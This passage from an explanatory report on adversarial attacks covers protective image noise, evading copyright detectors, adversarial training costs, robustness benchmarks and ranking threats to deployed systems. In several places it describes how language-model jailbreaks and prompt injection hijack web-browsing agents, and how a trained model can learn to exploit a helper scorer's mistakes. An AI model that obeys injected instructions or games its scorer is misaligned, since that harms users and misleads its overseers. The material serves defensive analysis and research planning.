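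A company that can remove the noise doesn't need to leave poisoned pictures out of its training data, which undermines one of the arguments for Nightshade. Its developers had reasoned that the tool would serve artists even if companies detected the poisoned pictures, because the companies would then leave them out of training, as the artists wanted.

Toolmakers could try to make the noise less regular and therefore harder to reconstruct, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* explores designs of this kind. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had already considered secret noise that varies from user to user. They thought it might stop a company from training against the tool, but not from waiting for a better model. Keeping the protection program secret would also not be enough against the method in the 2026 paper, because that method cleans the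 picture with an existing image model called FLUX and, unlike LightShed, does not need pairs of clean and protected examples.

The developers have never promised permanent protection. When Fawkes came out, Zhao expected people to find short-term ways around it but thought such tools would keep a significant role in the long run, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*. The Glaze paper says its authors are "under no illusion" that the tool will last, and presents it as some protection while laws catch up. The developers have also kept updating Glaze, and version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack, according to their website, the University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade*.

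Updates help artists more than they help people hiding their faces. More than 81% of the artists in the Glaze survey said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those artists worried less about the theft of their old styles. An artist can protect new paintings with the latest version of the program, and a copyist may have to wait for a way to remove the noise. Even a delay could help an artist who lives on commissions. But someone who posts work only because they believe the noise will protect it permanently may end up worse off than if they had kept it offline.

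### Getting music past a copyright detector

An uploader who wants to get past a copyright detector has similar reasons to keep the noise small. The detector compares each upload with a database of protected recordings, and the noise has to prevent a match without spoiling the music for listeners.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) implemented a well-known music-identification method as a neural network, which let them compute gradients. They altered music to fool this network, and the altered music also fooled AudioTag, a commercial detector, and Content ID, the system YouTube uses to find copyrighted material. This comes close to a practical attack because they did not need a copy of either company's system and an uploader controls the whole file.

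Whether uploaders need small noise depends on how much distortion their audience will accept. An uploader can alter a song as crudely as pirates alter a boxing match, for example by speeding it up or changing its pitch. But small noise is more useful for the song, because listeners who can easily find the original elsewhere have less reason to tolerate crude changes.

The platform also benefits most from being able to respond later when the upload is a song. YouTube keeps the file, so it could scan it again with a better detector or add the altered version to its database. Someone who wants a song to stay online for years has to get past every detector the platform adopts in that time, while a pirate streaming a live match only has to get past those in use during the match.

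## What defences against small noise cost and what they protect

The best-tested defence against small noise is adversarial training, in which developers train a model to classify attacked inputs correctly. Models trained this way resist small noise much better than ordinary models. But they take far more computation to train, usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs, and remain vulnerable to noise above the limit used in training.

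### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst to every image:

minimise over θ the average of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation around it is the defender's. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates a solution with projected gradient descent. For each batch of images, it computes and adds noise that misleads the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the noisy images. It needs new noise for the next batch because the old noise may not work against the new weights.

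Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten attack steps per image, as most researchers do. Each step requires another gradient calculation, and they estimate that a training step costs nine times as much as an ordinary one. (It probably costs less than eleven times as much because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels, not for the weights.)

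Robust networks also benefit from being larger and training on more images. Bartoldson's team trained their best one, which sorts tiny images into ten classes, partly on 300 million synthetic images. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, write that a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The attack steps explain only part of that increase, but larger networks and more data could account for much of the rest.

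Less demanding defences have a poor record. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, recall an earlier finding that most proposed defences only hid the gradient. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values before classifying an image, a very small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it gets stuck. The network's errors are still there, and an attacker can find them by estimating the gradient another way. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown by 2018 that 18 defences in all were weaker than their inventors had reported.

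### How robust the best models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, the attacks may change each pixel's colour values by up to 8/255 of their full range. The table shows how results have improved.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without a defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
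| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 model first. Other researchers had added a component called MeanSparse to that model, and their version correctly classified 75.28% of images under the standard attacks but 73.10% under a stronger attack. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, is harder. RobustBench's top model for CIFAR-100, from 2023, correctly classified 75.22% of clean images and 42.66% of attacked ones.

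The table understates the loss of clean accuracy because the 2024 model is much larger than the undefended network and learned from far more images. The best undefended models classify nearly all clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

To find out how far more computing power could raise robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of synthetic data. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, the main one reduces to

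loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the size of the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. The researchers calculate that this remaining loss corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% under attack.

The researchers estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The exact figure is very uncertain because it is several hundred million times the computation used for their best model, but it suggests that developers will need better methods as well as larger budgets. The researchers also found that a network with 79 million adjustable numbers beat the previous leader's design, which had 267 million, for the same amount of training computation.

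### When the noise changes what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people could beat the predicted limit of 90%. AutoAttack had caused their best model to misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team classified those altered images, and then the originals. Their average accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered versions. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy under attack would be 90.46%.

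The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, the noise made the object look so much like something else that most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%.

The study is very small, and its three judges were researchers assessing their own team's images. But it suggests that noise within a budget of 8/255 can change what a picture shows, at least when the picture is only 32 pixels wide and the attacker computes the noise against a robust network. By their count, about 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error come from images whose original label no longer fits.

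### Changing the background or drawing a line

A model can resist small noise very well and still fail when someone makes an obvious change to the input. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the network that Mądry's team had trained to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The network was the leading defence on MNIST in 2018, and nobody had broken it by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

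They imagined an attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter and only needs people to recognise what it shows. For MNIST, a person still had to be able to read the digit, so they barred the attack from changing any pixel brighter than 0.7 or any pixel within two steps of one. The attack could change all other pixels by any amount. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

A simpler attack drew a line across the digit in a random direction. If the network still classified the digit correctly, the attacker tried another line. The attack required no knowledge of the network or its training data, and it took a median of six queries to find an error.

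Gilmer and colleagues were not surprised by the result, because Mądry's team had trained the network only against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Gilmer's team doesn't report how an undefended network did, so we can't tell from the test whether the defence helped a little or made matters worse. Developers could also train a network on images with random lines, though an attacker might then switch to circles.

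Raising the budget to cover such attacks would not work either. Turning a black background pixel white is a change of 1 on this scale, and a budget of 1 would let an attacker replace a 3 with an 8.

### An attack that changes nothing

Gilmer's team also described a "test-set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Every model that makes mistakes on its test images is vulnerable, and a defence that causes more of those mistakes makes the attack easier.

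Eykholt and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The defence raised accuracy under repeated noise from 2.25% to 51.59% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.07% to 82.60%. An attacker submitting random clean images would therefore need about 14 on average to find one that the undefended network gets wrong, but only about 6 for the defended network.

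Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, disagreed with his colleagues that a model should be easier to attack if it errs on a larger share of the possible inputs. He argued that this share, which he called the volume of errors, usually doesn't matter for security. For any image and budget, the fast gradient sign method produces exactly one altered image. That image is a vanishingly small part of everything within the budget, yet it misleads most undefended models. He thought it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them, and use them against other models.

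Goodfellow's point is strongest for an attacker who has to use a particular picture, such as an advertiser with one image to post, because a mistake on some other picture would not help. An attacker who can choose among many pictures can make more use of ordinary errors, though each failed attempt may carry a risk. The errors from random lines on MNIST also meet two of Goodfellow's conditions, since anyone can find them quickly and produce more.

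He also thought it unrealistic to assume that attackers are always present or never present. To decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up, a developer has to estimate how often attacks will occur.

### The break-even rate

Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs by a percentage points and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by r points. Let q be the share of inputs that are attacked. Out of every 100 inputs, the defence adds (1 − q)·a errors on clean ones and prevents q·r errors on attacked ones. It reduces the total number of errors if

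q·r > (1 − q)·a, which means q > a/(a + r)

If a defence lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points on clean inputs and raises it by 60 on attacked inputs, it reduces total errors only when more than 7/67, or 10.4%, of inputs are attacks. If 5% of inputs are attacks, it would prevent 3 errors per 100 inputs but add 6.65.

| Comparison | Loss on clean inputs (a) | Gain under attack (r) | Break-even share |
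|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical defence | 7 | 60 | 10.4% |
| Networks of Eykholt and colleagues, repeated noise | 10.47 | 49.34 | 17.5% |
| The same networks, query attack | 10.47 | 38.65 | 21.3% |
| Best RobustBench model and the undefended network listed there | 1.10 | 73.71 | 1.5% |

The last figure is too favourable to the defence, because it compares a very large network with a smaller one that had less training data. The best RobustBench model would break even at 7.9% when compared with an undefended model that makes no mistakes on clean images.

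Raff and colleagues simplify the formula by assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is equally accurate on clean and attacked inputs. The break-even share of attacked inputs is then the loss in accuracy divided by the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to break even. These assumptions make the defence look better than it is, since even the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points under attack.

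### When the formula misleads

Errors are seldom all equally harmful. If a successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share becomes a/(a + k·r). Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An ordinary customer may return the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If the fraud does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the hypothetical defence is worthwhile once 0.12% of inputs are attacks. With spam, a successful attack may do less harm than an ordinary error, because losing an important email is usually worse than receiving one more advertisement. If it does a tenth as much harm, the break-even share rises to 54%.

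Only attacks that the defence can stop should count towards q. Training against small noise does little to help a spam filter if spammers blur logos or misspell words instead, even if a large share of incoming messages is spam. In the 2022 search of a phishing detector's logs, at most about 0.065% of the uncertain pages appeared to contain computed noise. At that rate, the hypothetical defence would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did at least about 180 times as much harm as an ordinary error. This figure is rough because the search could have missed attacks.

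Attackers may also respond to a defence against small noise by switching to larger changes, in which case the company loses clean accuracy without getting the expected protection. Or they may try again with different pictures. The best RobustBench model resists a single attack 73.71% of the time, but if each of ten pictures has an independent chance of getting past it, it would resist all ten only 4.7% of the time (0.7371¹⁰).

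The value of r depends on which attacks the defence's inventors thought of. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison for adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked copy. In that comparison, the defence beat an undefended model only when attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. Other researchers later broke the defence, which removed the basis for that figure. If a new attack cut the hypothetical defence's gain from 60 points to 10, its break-even share would rise from 10.4% to 41%.

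The formula also omits the extra cost of training, which the defence must recover by preventing errors. If errors on clean and attacked inputs cost the same, a defence that causes more errors than it prevents can never recover that cost, however expensive each error is.

### Protecting the system around the model

A company can often make an attack harder without changing the model, but Eykholt and colleagues think researchers have neglected this option. A widely used software library from IBM, where two of the team work, contains 31 defences against altered inputs, all of which either change the model or filter its inputs. The new paper also cites the sticker experiments on stop signs, which Kevin Eykholt led, as an example of researchers giving the attacker too much access.

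Their main example is an attack that Xu and colleagues published in 2023 on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. A doctor or nurse hides one improper request by making other requests that change the overall pattern. Even the version for an attacker with partial knowledge requires seeing about 24,700 of the week's 82,500 access records. A doctor who treats 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would see about 140 records. The attacker also needs the detector's weights. Someone with access to the records and weights would probably belong to the hospital's technical staff and could bypass the detector, so the hospital would do better to control that access.

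A second sensor can help because the attacker has to mislead both sensors at once. Gilmer and colleagues note that the iPhone's Face ID uses a depth map and a heat map of the face as well as an ordinary picture. A printed photograph has the right colours but is flat. Raff and colleagues recommend requiring something other than a face or voice. They suggest that the tax office in the Chinese invoice fraud could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key. A system that recognises callers by voice could accept calls only from registered phones.

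Human reviewers can catch the model's mistakes, as with the misread cheque. Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions, even if nobody suspects an attack. If careful reviewers find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen decisions, the true error rate is probably below 1%, and the rate of successful attacks can be no higher than the error rate. A company can use this limit in the break-even formula instead of guessing the attack rate.

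Limiting what a model can do reduces the damage when it is wrong. If an AI agent needs the user's permission to send a file, a misleading picture can't make it leak one unless the user approves. The leak from Google's command-line tool depended partly on a setting that let the tool act without asking.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can inconvenience users and create work for developers. A company that asks for permission too often may also teach its users to approve requests without reading them.

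### Extra layers can fail too

Gilmer and colleagues cite a report that hackers claimed to have broken Face ID soon after its release. In the iProov test, face-swapping software also got past checks for a live person. Extra layers of defence add code, and Evtimov's team often found weaknesses in the code that combined several models' answers.

A second layer of defence adds less when the same trick defeats both layers. If an attacker gets past each of two checks 10% of the time, independently, they get past both 1% of the time. But someone who can replace all the data coming from a phone may be able to fake the picture and the depth map together, in which case the second check adds much less.

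Eykholt and colleagues concede that their example of a defence outside the model, which watches for suspicious queries, fails if the attacker sends enough ordinary pictures between the trial images. But they argue that this takes time or money, and that an attacker who misjudges how many pictures to send can trigger an alarm. In their view, layers of defence do not have to be perfect to give a company time to respond. However, an attacker with a good surrogate model can arrive with a finished adversarial example, and Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary in that case.

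Raff and colleagues also concede that as a company closes other routes, attacking the model may become the easiest one left, so they want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. They would prioritise it now at banks, governments and firms whose models other companies build into their products.

They also think a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies for the Cylance antivirus product, whose model any customer could study. But training against small noise would not directly address an attack that adds harmless text to malware. The remedies they cite include a monotonic classifier, in which adding features to a file can never make it look safer.

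## How the realism of threats should set priorities

A company that spends money on defending against small-noise attacks has less for account checks and human reviewers, and researchers must similarly choose how to divide their time. Writers on the subject disagree about these priorities, partly because some want to protect deployed systems and others want to understand why neural networks fail.

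### Choosing problems by what attackers would do

Gilmer and colleagues recognise two reasons for studying adversarial examples, which are to learn how neural networks work and to protect systems from attackers. They object when researchers cite security to justify work that only helps explain neural networks. In their view, anyone who claims to improve security has to say which attacker the work would stop.

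Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that a designer first judge how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. The designer then combines that likelihood with the potential damage to estimate the risk, and compares the risk with the cost of a defence. Even a very damaging attack may not justify a defence if nobody is likely to try it. They want the attacker's cost to include working time, which researchers could estimate from how long it took to write the attack program.

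In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked whether well-known attacks contained a new idea, worked on a real system and assumed a realistic attacker. The attacks had new ideas but failed at least one of the other two tests. He suggested studying content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers instead.

Ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance are an unusually good target for small-noise attacks. An advertiser controls every pixel of the advertisement and wants it to look undamaged to customers. The blocker runs on the customer's computer, so the advertiser can install a copy and study it. But many ad blockers rely on web addresses and page code instead, so small noise doesn't affect them.

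Setting priorities by realism is difficult in practice because companies keep the systems that matter secret, so outsiders can rarely study them. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies publish outlines of their systems and reward researchers who report weaknesses. Research guided by criminals' current methods may also come too late to defend against new ones. The team therefore accepts that researchers may study attackers who know everything about a model, even if companies sensibly deal with common threats first.

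### Studying small noise as an unsolved problem

In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Catherine Olsson calls adversarial examples "highly worth studying" but considers most of the reasons people give for studying them too literal. She treats small noise as a proof of concept. A system that is safe only if its classifier never makes an obvious mistake is unsafe, whether or not anyone would attack it with noise.

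Carlini makes a similar point in a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He says of a well-known demonstration that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole, but that the demonstration points to something fundamental about machine-learning models. Ian Goodfellow's partial dissent from the 2018 paper also fits this view, because small noise is a quick way to find errors that an attacker can repeat.

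Suppose a factory machine stops when a camera recognises a hand near the blade. Research on small-noise attacks gives the machine's designer a good reason to add a physical guard, but it doesn't measure how often the camera will fail without an attacker. Random noise does far less damage than noise computed to fool the network, so a network that fails under attack may still be reliable in ordinary use.

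A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests less noble reasons for the topic's popularity. The problem fits into one short equation, researchers can work on it without knowing any particular industry, and the results are fun to read. The first two also help science, because researchers can compare results when everyone solves the same problem.

### Preparing for better attackers

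Many researchers think companies should assume the worst case and not rely on keeping their models secret. An employee may leak a model, or a customer may extract it from a product, as Skylight Cyber did with the Cylance antivirus software. AI systems that write attack programs also reduce the skill an attacker needs. A car sold in 2026 may still be on the road in 2040 and face attacks developed long after its sale.

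*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* extends this concern to the training of AI systems. Most plans for making advanced AI safe rely on helper models to train or check the main one. For example, if a helper scores the main model's answers and training rewards high scores, the main model may learn to produce answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes. Training searches for such answers automatically and can involve an enormous number of trials, so the evidence that criminals prefer simple tricks offers little reassurance. But the answers don't have to stay close to an original, so this argument supports work on robustness in general rather than on small noise.

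Predictions about attackers can also be badly wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2020 forecast by Gartner, a consultancy, that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. The evidence they collected in 2022 shows no sign of anything on that scale. More powerful AI systems can help criminals compute adversarial noise, but can also help them with other methods, such as making more convincing fake videos.

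A designer should look further ahead when the defence is slow to change. A platform can retrain its filter and scan old uploads again, so it can wait for signs of an attack. A manufacturer whose devices cannot receive updates has to prepare before selling them.

### Small noise as a test of the field

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that small-noise attacks matter because defending against them should have been one of the easier problems. The attacker wants a wrong label, a budget limits how much the attacker can change the input, and accuracy measures the result. Yet researchers have not solved the problem in more than a decade. Rando and colleagues see little hope for the vaguer problems of language models if researchers cannot make progress on one this well defined.

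Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer has forbidden. People disagree about which answers count as harmful, and nothing limits what an attacker may write. People still devise the best attacks, because gradients are less useful for text than for images. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but has to replace a word with a different one.

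Measuring success is harder too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can be wrong or open to attack. A defence that uses the same judge to block answers scores perfectly by definition. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies, including that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler. An image classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues answer that this may be true of typical attacks but is hardly true of the worst ones.

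Recent results on prompt injection make the pessimistic conclusion less certain. In the benchmark that gave attackers 15 attempts, they succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time. This is not a worst-case result, because a patient attacker can try more than 15 times. But it suggests that developers can make successful prompt injections much rarer without first solving small-noise attacks, which remain unsolved. Prompt injection can also be easier to measure than a jailbreak, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, because a tester can check whether the agent took a forbidden action, such as sending an email.

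### Whether progress on small noise has helped elsewhere

*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* quotes the 2018 paper's finding that the best defences against small-noise attacks essentially optimise the chosen measure of pixel change directly and seem not to work against other attacks. One example is the handwritten-digit network that failed when someone drew a line across the digit.

Attack methods have carried over much better. Aichberger's team attacked computer-using agents with much the same averaging that produced the 3D-printed turtle, and Fawkes and Glaze use adapted noise calculations to protect people's pictures. Research on small noise can therefore help anyone who wants to know how a new system fails.

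Researchers have been slower to apply what they learned about testing defences. Rando and colleagues report that some defences for language models seemed stronger in their first tests than they were, as many early defences against small noise had.

They ask researchers to say whether a paper is about a real weakness or about understanding the problem, and want readers to judge it accordingly. An attack on a deployed product can then be valuable even if nobody can define "harm" precisely, and researchers can study small noise without inventing an attacker who would use it.

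### What researchers study and what practitioners worry about

Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021.

| Feature of the paper | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Tests on images | 63% |
| Tests on malware, phishing or network intrusions | 5% |
| Considers only deep learning | 89% |
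| Experiments on a real machine-learning system | 20% |
| Does not mention costs or economics | 27% |

The surveyed papers came from security conferences, where researchers are likely to take more interest in real systems than at a general machine-learning conference. The survey covers every kind of attack on machine learning, and only about half of the papers considered attacks that evade a finished model.

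A 2020 study of 28 companies by Kumar and colleagues, as summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues, found that most participants worried mainly about poisoned training data and did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning. In a 2022 study of hundreds of practitioners, the usual reaction to the idea of defending against such attacks was "Why do so?"

A newer study had similar results but is too small to add much. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they had recruited at a conference in 2023. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five chose poisoned training data as the most likely kind of attack on these networks, two chose altered inputs, and one chose extracting information from the model.

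Such answers are weak evidence about the threat itself, because people who know little about an attack may worry too little or too much. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and asked a more useful question about what outsiders can do to their systems.

Only 4.1% of practitioners reported that outsiders could both send inputs and obtain the model, as a white-box attack requires. 34.6% reported the access that a black-box attack requires. The table compares the number of queries that practitioners allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed. Another 19.1% of practitioners gave no answer.

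| Queries | Practitioners who allowed this many | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

An attack that takes 1,000 queries would fit within the query limits of about 24% of these systems. Grosse and colleagues therefore want more research on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, or none. They also note that a company without a limit can easily add one.

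The survey also raises doubt about how well research on images applies in practice. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values. In the simple linear model, the advantage of computed noise over random noise is smaller for inputs with fewer values, falling from a factor of about 388 for a typical photograph to between 3 and 32 for inputs of this size. Many of these inputs are probably tables of amounts and dates rather than pictures, so "too slight for a person to notice" may not mean much for them.

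These figures measure only the opportunity for attack, since an outsider who can send inputs may have no reason to attack. They also rely on participants' descriptions of their own systems. Grosse and colleagues also found that practitioners who knew more about AI security did not restrict access more than others did.

### Rewarding people who build defences

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards researchers too much for breaking systems and too little for protecting them. Researchers can publish an attack if they find one system that fails under favourable conditions, but to publish a defence they must show that it withstands many attacks, including ones designed to defeat it, without making the system much slower or less accurate.

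Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another 15 surveys where the ratio could be calculated, it averaged 2.15 to 1. Among the papers cited in the 16 overviews, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.10 to 1 in security conferences and journals, but by only 1.12 to 1 in AI ones.

The total depends heavily on which overviews Zhang chose. Counting a paper once for every overview that cites it gives 1.40 attack papers for each defence paper. Leaving out one overview of black-box attacks lowers this ratio to 1.10, and leaving out one on mathematically guaranteed defences raises it to 1.92. Zhang also counts tools that hide people from face recognition as attacks, although people use them to protect themselves.

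Zhang's explanation is more convincing than the count because it fits the history of small-noise attacks, where many published defences soon failed. But companies may not need more papers. Zhang considers the objection that good defences already exist and the difficulty is building them into products. Some of the most useful measures, such as asking a user before an agent sends a file, would hardly justify a research paper. Zhang replies that if companies keep their defences private, nobody else can learn which ones work.

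In a 2021 talk, Carlini said he cared less about whether a defence is robust than about whether people learn something new from it. That is a sensible standard for research, but a company buying a defence needs it to work.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Grosse and colleagues note that it names poisoning and evasion, which includes small-noise attacks, but requires measures against them only "where appropriate". They consider that phrase essential because outsiders can reach only some systems.

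These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that a change to the law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives companies a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, but it is voluntary and does not specify how much to spend on defending against small-noise attacks. A company that decides a defence is not appropriate would still benefit from recording its reasons, for example in a ranking of threats.

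### Ranking the threats to a system

A company can rank the threats to a system by answering five questions about each one:

1. Who can alter the input, and how much of it?
2. What would they gain?
3. What is their cheapest method?
4. What harm would follow if it worked?
5. What would a defence cost, including the extra mistakes it causes on ordinary inputs?

In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) give a useful rule for the fourth question. A model's mistake counts as a successful attack only if a particular attacker could feasibly cause it and it defeats one of the system's purposes. If noise changes a label in a photo album from "husky" to "malamute", the model has made a mistake but probably caused no harm.

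If a company can estimate the numbers, a defence is worth buying when

N · s · d · h > C

N is the number of attacks a year, s the share that succeed now, d the share of successful attacks that the defence would prevent, h the harm from each successful attack, and C the yearly cost of the defence.

Suppose users would upload 10,000 pictures altered with small noise to a platform each year, and 5,000 of them would get past its filter and cause $20 of harm each. A defence that stops 60% of those 5,000 would block 3,000 pictures and save $60,000. But if nine in ten of the blocked users then rotate their picture and get it through anyway, the defence stops only 300 and saves $6,000. The amount a defence saves therefore depends on what attackers would do next, which a laboratory test of the defence does not measure.

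### Four examples

The table answers the questions for four systems.

| System | Who can alter the input, and why | Cheapest method | Possible harm | Cheap defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload filter | Any user, to advertise or harass | Visible noise, rotation or cropping | A banned picture stays online | Train on visible edits, limit accounts, scan again later |
| Car's sign reader | Anyone at the roadside, out of malice | Cover, remove or copy a sign | A crash | Compare signs with a map, keep the driver attentive |
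| Medical image reader | A clinic, to get paid | Send another patient's scan | A false payment or wrong treatment | Have the scanner sign its files |
| Web-browsing agent | Anyone who posts a picture or sells a product, for data or money | Written instructions | Leaked files or unwanted purchases | Ask the user before risky actions |

In the medical case, suppose an insurer pays for a knee operation if its model finds a badly worn joint in the patient's scan. A dishonest clinic has the scan as a file, so it can change every pixel without having to fool a camera. It could add small noise to a healthy patient's scan so that the model reports a worn joint.

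But a doctor who checks the claim would see a healthy knee, just as a bank teller sees the true amount on an altered cheque. A scan of another patient's worn knee would convince both the model and the doctor, without the clinic having to compute any noise. Adding small noise is better than swapping scans only if the insurer checks that the scan belongs to the right patient but nobody looks at the joint.

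An attacker who wants to hurt a patient might hide a tumour from a hospital's model. A doctor who reads the scan would still see the tumour, but the patient could come to harm if the hospital lets doctors skip scans the model labels healthy. Someone who has broken into the hospital's network could more easily make money by locking its records and demanding a ransom.

A digital signature would help against both attackers. The scanner computes a code from each file's exact contents and a secret key, then attaches it to the file. If anyone later changes even one pixel, the code no longer matches. Signing costs far less than adversarial training, but it cannot stop someone from putting the wrong patient in the scanner.

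For the web-browsing agent, sellers may be a more realistic threat than hackers. A seller could add noise to a product photo so that a shopping agent mistakes the product for a better one. Customers and the marketplace would see an ordinary picture, whereas they might notice a lie in the written description. The seller would not need the model's weights, because noise that changes how one model describes an image often works on commercial models too. There is no confirmed case of a seller doing this.

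### How the ranking can change

A reasonable order for spending on defences against small noise in particular is the agent, the upload filter, the medical image reader and then the car. This order is a judgement. It assumes that the agent can buy things without asking, the upload filter still misses simple visible edits, the insurer does not check whose scan it receives, and the car has a driver. Changing even one of these assumptions can alter the order.

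| Changed assumption | New order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks before each purchase | Filter, medical reader, agent, car | The buyer can look at the product and refuse |
| The filter catches simple visible edits | Filter, agent, medical reader, car | Users who already evade it lose their easiest methods |
| The insurer's software rejects scans of the wrong patient | Agent, medical reader, filter, car | The clinic can no longer swap scans |
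| The car drives itself | No change | Nobody has made small noise work on a road sign from a moving car |

Self-driving cars are in the last row because small noise is hard to place on a road sign, even though a mistake by one could kill someone. They would rank higher if the table covered all attacks, since no driver would be there to notice that someone had covered a stop sign.

In the second and third rows, small noise becomes more important because the company has blocked an easier attack. Companies should therefore repeat the ranking whenever they improve another defence. The ranking should also cover the ordinary code around the model, where Evtimov and colleagues often found weaknesses.

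A company can change the ranking of threats to its agent by switching models, without changing its defences. Written instructions in a picture would hijack about 20 of 10,000 agents if attacks succeeded at the single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5. Noise that has to produce an exact command would probably hijack none, because the attacker does not have the model's weights.

If the company moves its agents to an open-weight model, the attacker can compute noise for that exact model. In the Windows experiments, such noise worked at least 38% of the time, even when the agent reached the picture only after several steps. At that rate, the attacker would hijack 3,800 of the 10,000 agents. The real number would probably be lower because the laboratory conditions favoured the attacker, but small noise, which was almost no threat before the move, would become a serious one.
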